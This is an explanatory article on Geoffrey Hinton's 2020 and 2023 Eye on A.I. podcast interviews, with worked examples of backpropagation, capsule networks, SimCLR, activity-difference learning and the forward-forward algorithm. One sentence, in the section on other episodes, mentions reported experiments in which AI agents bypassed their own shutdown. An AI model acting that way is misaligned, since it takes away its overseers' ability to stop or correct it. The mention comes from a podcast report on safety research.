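# Geoffrey Hinton's interviews on the Eye on AI podcast

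## The episodes, their dates and the ideas they assume

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks underlies much of present-day artificial intelligence (AI). He is the guest in two episodes of Eye on A.I., a podcast by the journalist Craig S. Smith, from December 2020 and January 2023. In both, they discuss how machines and brains learn. The episodes came out before Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn the public about AI.

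### Hinton, Smith and the podcast

Hinton traces his interest in the brain to the mid-1960s, when a school friend told him that memories might be spread across many brain cells rather than stored in individual ones. He recalled in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post that the idea came from holograms, and he has wondered ever since how the brain stores memories. He took a doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s. In the 1980s he and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski created the Boltzmann machine, an early neural network that can find patterns in unlabelled data. He spent most of his career at the University of Toronto, where in 2012 he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The investment firm Radical Ventures credits their paper with setting off a decade of rapid innovation. In 2013 he went to work for Google, according to the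 Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

Smith was a New York Times correspondent for many years. According to the description of Eye on A.I., he aims to put incremental advances into a broader context and consider what the technology means for the world. He covers politics as well as research, and in 2020 he devoted six episodes to the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government.

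Eye on A.I. has run since 2018 and had reached 353 episodes by early June 2026, roughly 280 hours of audio, with a median length of 49 minutes. Smith calls it biweekly, but it comes out about once a week, and he released 82 episodes in 2025. The early guests were mostly researchers. The podcast's own list of its first 39 episodes includes Richard Sutton on reinforcement learning, Bengio with his brother Samy, LeCun, and Sejnowski. Smith therefore interviewed Bengio and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and Sejnowski, who co-invented the Boltzmann machine with him, before he interviewed Hinton. By 2025 most guests were company founders and executives.

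### The two interviews

| Number | Title | Release date | Length | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | Geoff Hinton on his quest to decode learning in the brain | 18 December 2020 | 39 min | Yes |
| 114 | Geoffrey Hinton: Unpacking The Forward-Forward Algorithm | 19 January 2023 | 58 min 44 s | None on the show's own episode page; the podcast app Metacast advertises transcripts for every episode |

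Episode 63 is easy to count twice because it has two titles. The one in the table comes from Eye on A.I.'s *Geoff Hinton on his quest to decode learning in the brain*. A second web page, Eye on A.I.'s *Future Casting AI With Geoff Hinton* (2020), is also numbered 63 and has a slightly different blurb. The two blurbs plainly describe the same conversation, since in both Smith places Hinton at the "outer reaches" of machine-learning research and promises a discussion of his work of the past year and his view of what is on the horizon.

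Some references also date the interview to 2021, because the transcript appeared again that January. The second web page supports 2020. Its copyright line is from 2020, and on it Smith gives Hinton's age as 73, which Hinton reached on 6 December 2020. Copyright lines can be out of date and Hinton was 73 for most of 2021, so this evidence is weak alone, but it fits a release on 18 December 2020.

The show's own page, Eye on A.I. (2023), and the podcast directories date episode 114 to 19 January 2023. One directory lists its length as 58 minutes 44 seconds, and another rounds this to 59 minutes.

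Hinton may also be audible in episode 113, "Setting the stage for 2023", though nothing found so far shows it. Smith released the hour-long compilation on 2 January 2023. Eye on A.I. (2023) describes it as a return to earlier conversations about how deep learning got to where it is, but names no guests. A listener's partial transcript of Eye on A.I.'s *Setting the Stage for 2023* (2023) includes LeCun and an unnamed speaker who discusses the Boltzmann machine and refers to an assumption "that we make" about it. The "we" could fit either of the machine's inventors, Hinton or Sejnowski. The rest of the passage, on electrodes, the cortex and what a network does during its "sleep period", sounds much more like Sejnowski, whose 2020 interview covered machine dreams and the algorithms of the brain. Hinton could still appear in the part of the episode that the transcript doesn't cover. Any such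 clip would come from an older conversation, and the table leaves the compilation out.

A search of the archive for Hinton's name also returns the episode after number 114, in which Sejnowski is the guest and the forward-forward algorithm comes up again.

The show's listings up to 6 November 2026 contain no third episode with Hinton and none in which he is the guest on AI risk. This finding does not cover episode 136 (from 2023), the weeks between March and mid-May 2025, one week in June 2026, or August and September 2026, so a third interview could fall in one of those gaps. It would be a little odd if an interview with so famous a guest were not mentioned elsewhere, but that is a guess about publicity, not a check of the archive.

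Smith discussed risk with other guests. His November 2023 interview with LeCun has a chapter headed "Is AI a Threat To Society?", according to the listing in Eye on A.I., and in December 2025 he talked to Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research about experiments in which AI agents bypassed their own shutdown. In October 2026 his guest was Sutskever, Hinton's former student. Hinton's absence from these conversations therefore reflects the dates of his two visits more than the show's interests.

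### Neural networks

Both interviews assume some background that a newcomer will need. Early AI researchers had two rival ideas about how to build an intelligent machine, as Hinton explained in a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). One camp saw reasoning as the core of intelligence and built programs around logic. The other, much smaller, took inspiration from the brain and tried to make artificial neural networks work. Rothman (2023) writes in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that the brain's networks of neurons change with every action and thought.

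An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came along, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, called the unit's activity, goes to the next layer of units. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden". The network's knowledge lies in its weights rather than in statements someone wrote, and it is spread over all of them, much as Hinton's school friend imagined memories to be.

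Without the fixed rule, a network would gain nothing from having more than one layer. If each layer only multiplied and added, one could multiply the weights of two layers together and get a single layer that did the same job.

### How backpropagation changes a weight

A new network has random weights and gives useless answers. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how to change the weights to improve its answers. A network with four weights is enough to show every step.

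Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units, A and B, and one output unit. The weights from the input are 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and the weights to the output are 0.6 from A and −0.4 from B. The hidden units use the rule just described, and the output unit adds its weighted inputs. We feed in 2 and want the output to be 1.

The forward pass comes first. A's activity is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and B's is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The output is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.4, which is too low. A usual measure of the error is half the squared difference between output and target:

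$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.18$$

We now want the slope of *E* for each weight, which is how fast the error would rise if we raised that weight slightly. The slope for the output itself is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is negative because raising the output would reduce the error. The effect of a weight leading into the output unit is proportional to the activity that passes through it, so the slope is −0.6 × 1 = −0.6 for the weight from A and −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3 for the weight from B.

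The first layer is harder because there are no target values for A and B. The method therefore sends the error signal backwards through the same connections. A receives −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36, meaning that more activity in A would help. B receives −0.6 × (−0.4) = +0.24, meaning that more activity in B would hurt, because B pushes the output down. (If either unit's total had been negative, the rule would have set its output to zero, and its signal would also be zero.) Multiplying each signal by the input, 2, gives slopes of −0.72 and +0.48 for the first-layer weights.

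Finally, every weight moves a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is the old weight minus 0.1 times the slope.

| Connection | Old weight | Slope of the error | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.50 | −0.72 | 0.572 |
| Input to B | 0.25 | +0.48 | 0.202 |
| A to output | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.660 |
| B to output | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.370 |

When the network runs again on the same input, its output is about 0.61 instead of 0.4, and the error falls from 0.18 to about 0.08. Training repeats this process over many examples until the network gives good answers on inputs it was not trained on.

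Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward pass and one backward pass, which makes training large networks practical. One could also find the slopes by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network. That would be fine for four weights, but AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers, and each would have needed a separate run at every step.

Several researchers contributed to backpropagation. In the Eye on A.I. compilation, LeCun says its basic form existed from the 1960s in optimal control, the mathematics of steering systems, and that he stumbled on something close to it around 1983. He thinks earlier neural-network researchers missed it mostly because they used binary neurons, which are either on or off. A small change to a weight usually leaves such a neuron's output unchanged, so the slope is zero and there is no signal to send back. In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart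 and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method widely known.

Two steps in the worked example matter for what Hinton and Smith go on to discuss. To compute A's signal, we had to reuse the weight 0.6 in the backward direction, and to compute the slopes, we had to remember the activities from the forward pass. A computer can easily do both, but it is much less clear whether a brain could do either, since a connection between two neurons carries signals one way.

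### Supervised and unsupervised learning

The example shows supervised learning, because somebody supplied the right answer, 1. In supervised learning, each training input comes with a label, and the network learns to produce the label from the input. AlexNet learned this way from more than a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The labels are the expensive part of supervised learning. Smith introduced an episode about the labelling company Labelbox by saying that AI's "dirty little secret" is that so much of the field depends on hordes of unskilled workers.

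In unsupervised learning, the network gets only the raw data, without labels, and has to find structure in it. One simple way is to use the input as the target. In the network above, the target would then be 2 instead of 1, the signal at the output would be 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, and every later step would follow the same procedure as before. A network can therefore use backpropagation with or without labels, so whether the brain uses backpropagation is a separate question from whether it needs labels. LeCun and others use the term "self-supervised" for methods that take their targets from the data itself, which form one large branch of unsupervised learning.

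Learning without labels is attractive partly because of cost and partly because images contain far more information than their labels. AlexNet took in each photograph as 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), while a label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries at most ten bits, about as much information as ten coin tosses. A learner that relies on labels therefore gets very little information to learn from per picture. Young children seem to need few labels, since they see a great deal and hear the names of only some of it, and this is much of the appeal for anyone who wants to understand the brain.

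The drawback of learning without labels is that nothing indicates which parts of the data matter. A network trained to reproduce every pixel of a photograph of a dog on a lawn may learn mostly about the grass, which takes up more of the picture and is harder to copy. What an unsupervised network learns therefore depends heavily on the task its designer sets in place of the labels.

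## December 2020: capsules, contrastive learning and the brain

In the full transcript, which Smith published as *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research*, Hinton said that his main goal in life had been to understand how the brain works. He called the technology that came out of the attempt "useful spinoff", not what he was after. He judged his own research partly by whether a brain could do the same thing.

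Hinton spoke from his home in Toronto, according to Eye on A.I. Smith had interviewed him in 2017 for a New York Times profile that led to Smith's enthusiasm for deep learning, according to a biographical note in Synced's copy of the transcript, *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI*. Smith opened by listing the past year's papers, and Hinton sorted them into three topics: capsules, a method called SimCLR, and a theory of how the brain might learn.

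### Capsules

Most image-recognition networks in 2020 were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small feature detectors at every position in a picture. A detector that can find an eye in one corner can therefore find one in another, but it may still miss an eye that is larger or on its side. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), which Hinton wrote with Kosiorek, Sabour and others, noted that adding copies of every detector for every size and angle soon becomes unmanageable.

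Hinton's second complaint was about perception. People can see a square turned 45 degrees either as a tilted square or as an upright diamond, and what they know about the shape depends on which they see. A convolutional network has only one representation of it. Hinton wanted networks to understand a shape relative to a frame of reference, as people do.

A capsule is a group of units that together represent one part or object and its pose, meaning its position, size and orientation. In the first versions, a capsule for a possible eye predicted where the face should be, and so did a capsule for a possible nose. If these predictions, which Hinton calls votes, agreed, the network activated its face capsule. But a circle might be a left eye, a car's back wheel or a doorknob, so its capsule had to vote for all of them, and nearly all the votes that reached any one object were wrong. A procedure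 called dynamic routing was meant to send each vote to an object it fit, but it was complicated to get working.

The 2019 version works out what each part is before the parts vote. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, in which the representation of each piece changes in response to the others. Hinton gave the example of the word "may", whose representation becomes more like that of a month next to "June" and more like that of an auxiliary verb next to "would". Similarly, a circle becomes more likely to be an eye when there is a triangle in the right place to be a nose.

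The network has two stages. The first describes an image as a set of parts. For handwritten digits, it has 24 possible parts, each with a learned template of 11 by 11 pixels. After training, these templates look like pen strokes. For each part, the first stage outputs the probability that the part is present and six numbers for its pose. It then moves, turns and stretches the templates to match those poses and assembles them into a copy of the image. Training brings this copy closer to the original image.

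The second stage finds whole objects that would account for the parts. Suppose a face capsule has learned that a nose sits one unit below the centre of a face, at (0, −1) in the face's own coordinates. The network infers a face centred at (10, 20) in the image, at twice the standard size and rotated 90° anticlockwise. The rotation takes (0, −1) to (1, 0), doubling gives (2, 0), and adding the centre gives a predicted nose at (12, 20). If the face were upright at the same size, the prediction would be (10, 18). The learned (0, −1) is the same in both cases. Kosiorek and colleagues therefore keep the relation between object and part in the weights, and the relation between object and viewer, which changes with every new view, in the activities.

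To score how well the objects explain part *m*, which has pose $\mathbf{x}_m$, the network adds up the predictions of all the object capsules *k*:

$$\text{score}_m=\sum_k s_{k,m}\,f_{k,m}(\mathbf{x}_m)$$

Here $f_{k,m}(\mathbf{x}_m)$ is large when the part is close to where object *k* predicts it, and the share $s_{k,m}$ is the weight given to that prediction. The network computes the share by multiplying the probability that object *k* is present by the probability that the object includes part *m*, then dividing by the total of these products over all objects and parts. Training raises the score, with extra terms that encourage the network to use only a few object capsules for each image. Hinton still described parts as voting for wholes when he talked to Smith, but in this scheme the wholes predict the parts, which allowed the team to drop dynamic routing.

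To test the result, the team sorted images into ten clusters by which object capsules were active, and only then matched the clusters to the ten digits. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this gave 98.7% accuracy. A simple classifier that learned just 250 numbers from the labels reached 99.0%. Hinton compared this use of labels to a mother telling her child the names of cows and sheep, which the child can already tell apart.

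The 98.7% figure is probably a little high. When the team compared variants of the model, the full version averaged 95.3% on the standard digits and varied a lot between runs. It averaged 98.7% on digits shifted around a larger frame, with exactly the same spread as the headline figure, so the headline figure probably comes from that test. In the same comparison, replacing the transformer with an ordinary network cut accuracy on the standard digits to 27.1%, which supports Hinton's emphasis on letting parts interact.

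The network did much worse on photographs. It scored 55% on house numbers from street scenes, close to the best result at the time, but only 25% on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR10, and the best rival method scored 57.6%. Kosiorek and colleagues blamed the network's fixed templates, which were too simple for real objects, and its inability to model backgrounds.

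Smith introduced capsules as "solving the problem" of changing viewpoints. Hinton had been more careful when the first capsule papers came out in 2017. He told a conference audience not to believe in capsules until they worked on large datasets, as reported in the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*.

So far they have not passed that test. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) reported that nobody had scaled up the 2017 design despite major efforts, and argued that it probably can't be done. They found that the network didn't form the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was its main purpose. They studied the 2017 design, not the 2019 one, but the CIFAR10 result gives little reason to think the newer one would have done better.

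Researchers still use capsules in specialist work. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) lists medical images and text classification among their uses, and *Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-training Capsule Networks* (2025) applies them to small medical datasets. In mainstream vision, transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). Hinton was partly right about this, since an idea he praised in the interview has lasted much better than capsules. When Smith asked him about a new paper that applied a transformer directly to image patches, he replied that letting pieces interact until it is clearer what they are seemed a very good way to build representations.

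### SimCLR and contrastive learning

The second topic was a different way of learning from unlabelled images. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two views of the same thing and different outputs for different things. Hinton traced the idea to work he did with Sue Becker in the early 1990s, which never worked well for images. Other researchers revived it in 2018, and he credited Ting Chen, of Google's Toronto lab, with making it work considerably better. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, called their version SimCLR. It works as follows:

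1. Take a batch of *N* images and make two altered views of each, 2*N* views in all. Each view is a random crop of the image, resized, with random changes to its colours and some blur.
2. Run every view through a convolutional network called ResNet-50, which turns it into 2,048 numbers.
3. Use a small extra network to reduce these to 128 numbers, written **z**.
4. Adjust the weights of both networks by backpropagation so that each view's **z** is closer to its partner's and further from all the others.

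The loss, or error to reduce, for a view *i* whose partner is *j* is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is 1 for two outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar wrong answers count. The sum covers every view in the batch except *i* itself.

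With two images there are four views. If a view has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each of the other two, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22 + 1.22) = 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Hinton pointed out to Smith that making the partners similar is trivial by itself, because the network could give every image the same output. All the similarities would then be 1, the fraction would be one third, and the loss would rise to 1.10. The negative examples, which are the views of other images, rule out this solution.

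A batch of *N* images produces 2*N* views, and the negatives for each pair are the other 2(*N* − 1) views in the batch. The largest batches had 8,192 images, which gave each pair 16,382 negatives. In short training runs, large batches worked considerably better than small ones.

The colour changes prevent what Hinton called cheating. Two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of red, green and blue, so a network can match them by colour without learning anything about shapes. Chen and colleagues found that no single kind of alteration was enough to produce good representations, even when the network could match the pairs almost perfectly. Cropping combined with colour distortion worked best. Stronger colour distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% in one set of tests, but slightly lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels.

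The main test used ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train AlexNet. After training without labels, the team removed the small extra network, froze the rest and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. It picked the right category out of 1,000 for 76.5% of images, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The comparison isn't quite even, because SimCLR needed a network with 375 million weights to match one with 24 million. At equal size it reached 69.3%. Hinton himself told Smith that SimCLR needed a larger network to match the labelled result.

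SimCLR's advantage was clearer when labels were scarce. With about 13 labelled photographs per category, a standard ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR had the right answer among its top five predictions 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for one trained only on those labels.

Smith asked whether this resembled LeCun's attempts to predict the next frame of a video. Hinton said that predicting the frame itself was different, but that one could train a network to extract a representation of the next frame that is easy to predict from the current one. That would again be contrastive learning, with the question about crops replaced by whether two frames came from the same video.

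Contrastive learning is still used, mostly in a form that Hinton and Smith did not discuss. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) used images and their captions as the matching pairs, and Google's SigLIP 2 (2025) still trains on matched and mismatched captions. Models turned out to be able to learn from images alone without mismatched pairs, as Meta's DINOv3 (2025) does.

### Could the brain use backpropagation?

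Neither capsules nor SimCLR explains how a brain could learn, since both use backpropagation to set their weights, and neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain can do anything similar. In the four-weight network described earlier, the backward pass reused the forward weights. To do the same, the brain would need a separate return connection for each forward one and some way to keep their strengths equal. This objection has weakened because artificial networks can still learn when their return connections have fixed random strengths.

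A harder problem is that error signals can be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. In the same network, unit A's error signal was −0.36 and unit B's was +0.24. The errors would also have to reach each neuron without getting mixed up with the activity that represents what the animal sees or hears.

In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, again including Hinton, proposed an answer. They suggested that feedback connections, which run throughout the cortex, change the activity of the neurons they reach. This change serves as the error signal, so errors don't need to be sent as separate messages. They called this neural gradient representation by activity differences, or NGRAD.

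Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.6 when it has only the input from below. Feedback from higher layers, which have more information about the right answer, then moves it to 0.7. The difference, +0.1, means that the neuron should have been more active. If the neuron sending it input has an activity of 0.8 and the step size is 0.1, the change in the weight between them is

$$\Delta w = 0.1 \times 0.8 \times (0.7-0.6) = 0.008$$

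The connection gets slightly stronger, and next time the input from below will bring the neuron a little closer to 0.7 without feedback. If feedback had lowered the activity to 0.5, the difference would have been −0.1 and the connection would have weakened by the same amount. The neuron never fires at a negative rate, and all the information needed for the update is available at the connection. But the method works only if feedback pushes each neuron in a helpful direction by roughly the right amount, and the learning rule can't ensure that.

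Hinton told Smith that this rule implies spike-timing-dependent plasticity, an effect biologists have found in real brains. In this effect, a connection tends to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and to weaken when it fires just after. If the receiving neuron's activity is rising, more of its spikes will come after the sender's than before, so the connection should strengthen. In 1987, before biologists discovered this effect, Hinton and James McClelland had suggested using activity differences as errors.

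Jang, Flores and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They stimulated connections in slices of mouse brain for a fifth of a second at a time, at either 25 or 50 pulses a second, while injecting matching current into the receiving neuron.

| First half | Second half | Strength afterwards (1 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 1.42 |
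| High | Low | 0.73 |
| Low | Low | 1.12 (no significant change) |
| High | High | 1.09 (no significant change) |

The first two conditions have the same total activity but opposite effects. The constant high rate has the most activity but leaves the connection about as it was, which is evidence against the older idea that neurons simply strengthen their connections when they are active together. These results are good evidence that a connection can respond to changes in activity, but much weaker evidence that the brain uses backpropagation, because Jang and colleagues imposed the changes themselves, tested 11 to 18 cells per condition, and used cells from the hippocampus rather than the cortex. Nobody has yet shown that natural feedback produces the right changes.

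Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. They simulated a cortex in which some cells represent what the animal perceives and others signal errors. Their model learns continuously, whereas the NGRAD example needs activity before and after feedback. They cite recordings from people, monkeys, mice and birds in which neurons respond when events differ from what the animal expected. Both proposals are still open. According to *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, it is not known how the brain finds the right connections to change.

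By December 2020, Hinton had doubts about whether the brain uses backpropagation, though for different reasons from the neuroscientists. He thought the brain could implement it using activity differences, if a bit clumsily, but that it was "too good an algorithm for the brain". Backpropagation is good at packing a lot of knowledge into a modest number of weights, such as a billion, which he put at roughly the number in a cubic millimetre of brain. People have trillions of connections but live for only one or two billion seconds. Even over two billion seconds, ten trillion connections works out to 5,000 for each second of experience. He argued that a different method would probably suit such a learner better.

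Hinton had tried to find an alternative to backpropagation that the brain might use, and he called it back relaxation. The network extracts parts from an image, works out the whole from the parts, and then predicts each part again from the whole. This prediction draws on more of the image than the first extraction did. The network learns to make the extracted and predicted parts agree when they come from the same image and disagree when they come from different ones, as in SimCLR. Information moves back only one layer each time the network sees an image, so the method is slower than backpropagation, but it seemed much easier to fit into a brain.

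Hinton then compared back relaxation properly with a method he had introduced in 2006, which trains a network one layer at a time from the bottom up, without top-down predictions. The old method did about as well. Hinton said he hadn't done the controls carefully enough and called the result a huge disappointment. He still hoped to make back relaxation work better, and thought it might one day merge with capsules and SimCLR, since in all three a network learns by making different views or predictions agree.

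### Unsupervised learning and large models

Hinton expected most learning, in people and machines, to be unsupervised. He told Smith that researchers had changed their minds about this twice. In 2006 they found that deep networks learned well if first trained without labels. Later they decided that training with labels alone was enough. With bigger networks and datasets, they returned to unsupervised training for language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

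Hinton gave reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards and penalties, a small role as "the icing on the cake". He said that rewards carry too little structure to teach anyone how the world works, and that people don't want to learn to see by stubbing their toes. He also questioned whether supervised learning is a separate category for a child, since a child who sees a cow while its mother says "cow" is learning another correlation between a sight and a sound.

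Smith suggested that a model like GPT-3 works by searching the internet for a match. Hinton said this was wrong because the model condenses its data into its weights and can complete a story in ways quite unlike the closest match on the web. When Smith mentioned the billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) in transformers, Hinton replied that transformers had fewer than convolutional networks. That may be true of some vision models, but GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, thousands of times as many as ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

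Hinton expected large models to be useful partly for training smaller ones. In a technique called distillation, a large network finds the patterns in the data, and a smaller one that can run on a phone learns from the large one. He compared the two networks to a caterpillar, which is built for eating, and the butterfly it becomes, which is built for travelling and mating. He was working on better versions of distillation.

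Hinton brought up the psychologist Gary Marcus, who says that language models don't understand anything, and responded with the example of a robot arm at Google. If the arm reports that it is opening a drawer and taking out a block, and then does so, Hinton found it very hard to deny that it understands what is going on. He gave no dates for any of this and didn't say how capable large models might become.

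According to the transcript, Smith didn't ask about danger from AI, lost jobs or misuse, and Hinton didn't raise them. The conversation was about research papers, so the omission is little evidence of what Hinton thought. He brought up adversarial examples, pictures that look alike to a network and quite different to a person, or the reverse, but only to show that networks rely on texture more than people do. When Smith asked about Google's patent application for capsules, Hinton said it was protection against lawsuits. The closest thing to a warning is the sign-off in Synced's copy, where Smith tells listeners that the singularity, the supposed moment when machines outstrip people, may not be near, but that AI is about to change their world.

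## January 2023: the forward-forward algorithm

When Hinton returned to Eye on A.I. in January 2023, he had a new proposal for how the brain might learn, called the forward-forward algorithm. It has no backward pass, whereas back relaxation, which he had described to Smith two years earlier, still sent information back down the network. A few weeks before the interview, Hinton had introduced the new algorithm at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and in the paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm: Some Preliminary Investigations* (2022).

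No transcript of the interview has turned up. The promotional show notes from Eye on A.I. list the algorithm, neuroscience and the future of deep learning as topics, but they don't quote Hinton. They don't mention language models, consciousness or danger from AI either, but whether he discussed these is unknown, because a short blurb could easily leave out several minutes of an hour's conversation. The technical ideas are better documented, because Hinton set them out in the paper and other researchers have since tested them.

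In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks*, the abstract of his conference talk, Hinton (2022) promised a method that doesn't require neurons to pass back error signals or remember their activities, and that could learn from a stream of sensory input without interrupting it. In the week of the talk, he explained to Radical Ventures, a firm in which he is an investor, that someone watching a video can't keep stopping to run their brain backwards.

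Hinton had himself worked on ways for real neurons to implement backpropagation, and in 2020 he thought the brain could do it through activity differences (NGRADs). He had since become more skeptical. In the forward-forward paper, quoted in TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022), he called backpropagation implausible as a model of the cortex "despite considerable effort to invent ways" for real neurons to do it.

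### How a layer learns

The method replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real ("positive") data and one on false ("negative") data. Each layer learns to be very active for real data and less active for false data. For handwritten digits, it works as follows:

1. Join an image and its correct label into one list of numbers. This is a positive example. For a negative example, do the same with a wrong label.
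2. Run the example through the first layer and add up the squares of the units' activities. The total is the layer's goodness.
3. Compare the goodness with a threshold to get the probability that the example is real.
4. Change the layer's weights to raise the goodness if the example is positive and lower it if the example is negative.
5. Rescale the activities to a standard length and pass them to the next layer, which repeats the process.

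Positive and negative examples both use real images, so the network can tell them apart only by learning which labels go with which shapes.

*Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the formula for step 3. If the units have activities $y_j$ and the threshold is $\theta$, the probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G-\theta)}},\qquad G=\sum_j y_j^2$$

Suppose a layer has three units with activities of 1, 2 and 0.5. Its goodness is 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25. With a threshold of 3, the exponent is −2.25 and the layer assigns a probability of about 0.90 that the data are real. If the goodness were 3, the probability would be 0.5.

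The weight update follows from this formula. A common choice for a yes-or-no question is to raise the logarithm of *p* for positive data and of 1 − *p* for negative data. With a step size of 0.1, the change in the weight from an input *x* to a unit with activity *y* is then

$$\Delta w=+0.1\times 2(1-p)\,x\,y\ \text{ (positive)},\qquad \Delta w=-0.1\times 2p\,x\,y\ \text{ (negative)}$$

If one input to the unit with activity 2 is 0.5, the weight on that input rises by only 0.019 when the data are real, because the layer is already nearly right. When the data are false, the layer gives a high probability to the wrong answer, so the weight falls by 0.181, more than nine times as much. The rule uses the activity at each end of the connection and the goodness of the layer, so it needs no signal from the layers above. That backward signal was the part of backpropagation that seemed so hard to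 fit into a brain.

Step 5 prevents later layers from relying on the size of their input. The three activities above have a length of √5.25, or about 2.29. If they went to the next layer unchanged, that layer could recognise real data from their size alone and would have nothing new to learn. Dividing each activity by 2.29 gives 0.44, 0.87 and 0.22. A false example with activities half as large (0.5, 1 and 0.25) would have a goodness of only 1.31, but rescaling would give the same three numbers. The next layer therefore has to find a difference in the pattern of activity. *HCL-FF* (2026) describes this as decoupling the goodness from the features that the layer passes on.

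To classify a new digit, one can run the image once with each of the ten possible labels and choose the label with the highest total goodness. This takes little computation for ten digits but a lot for ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

The method also works without labels. Hinton made false images by combining parts of two different digits with a mask, so that small areas looked right but the whole did not. Because each layer learns from its own inputs and outputs, an engineer can put a component with unknown workings between two layers, whereas backpropagation would need a mathematical model of it.

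### Results on digits and small photographs

Hinton tested the method on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, the photographs that had defeated his capsules.

| Test | Forward-forward error | Backpropagation error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36% | About 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41–46% | 37–39% |

The digit network had four layers of 2,000 units. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the difference between the methods is only a few digits and means very little. According to TechTalks, forward-forward took 60 passes through the training data to reach a result that backpropagation reached in about 20. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it was a few percentage points worse. Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton’s Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (2022) called these results competitive, which is fair for a first attempt, although both methods made far more errors than good convolutional networks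 did by 2022.

The digit result can be reproduced, but not easily. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) reports an independent attempt that reached 1.37% error. Hinton's paper had left out the threshold, the learning rate and other settings, and the usual starting points for backpropagation did not work well. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 10 improved performance by about 8% but made training much slower. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* reports about 92% accuracy for the original method on the same digits, and *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reports 97%, both below Hinton's 98.6%.

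Hinton wrote that the method was "comparable in speed to backpropagation", which may be true of a single pass but isn't true of a whole training run. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) compared the two on small networks and found that forward-forward matched backpropagation's accuracy on digits and pictures of clothing but took 4 to 13 times as long to train. Hinton was more cautious about accuracy, writing that the method didn't generalise quite as well on several of his toy problems and was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power was not an issue.

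### Larger networks and harder images

The main criticism of forward-forward is that, although it works on digits, it falls behind backpropagation as networks get deeper and pictures more varied. *DeeperForward* traces part of the problem to Hinton's use of squared activities and length normalisation, which cause badly scaled features and units that stop responding. These problems mostly confined the original method to shallow networks. Using the average activity as the goodness, with a different normalisation, made it possible to train a 17-layer network.

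The comparison in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (Yousefiramandi, 2026) is the most useful because it shows how much the results depend on the network. A simple version of forward-forward did very badly on a standard convolutional network but well on one designed for the algorithm. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* replaces goodness with a comparison between the layer's activity and a learned prototype for each category. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) includes a harder test, Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories of small photographs.

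| Test | Forward-forward accuracy | Backpropagation accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
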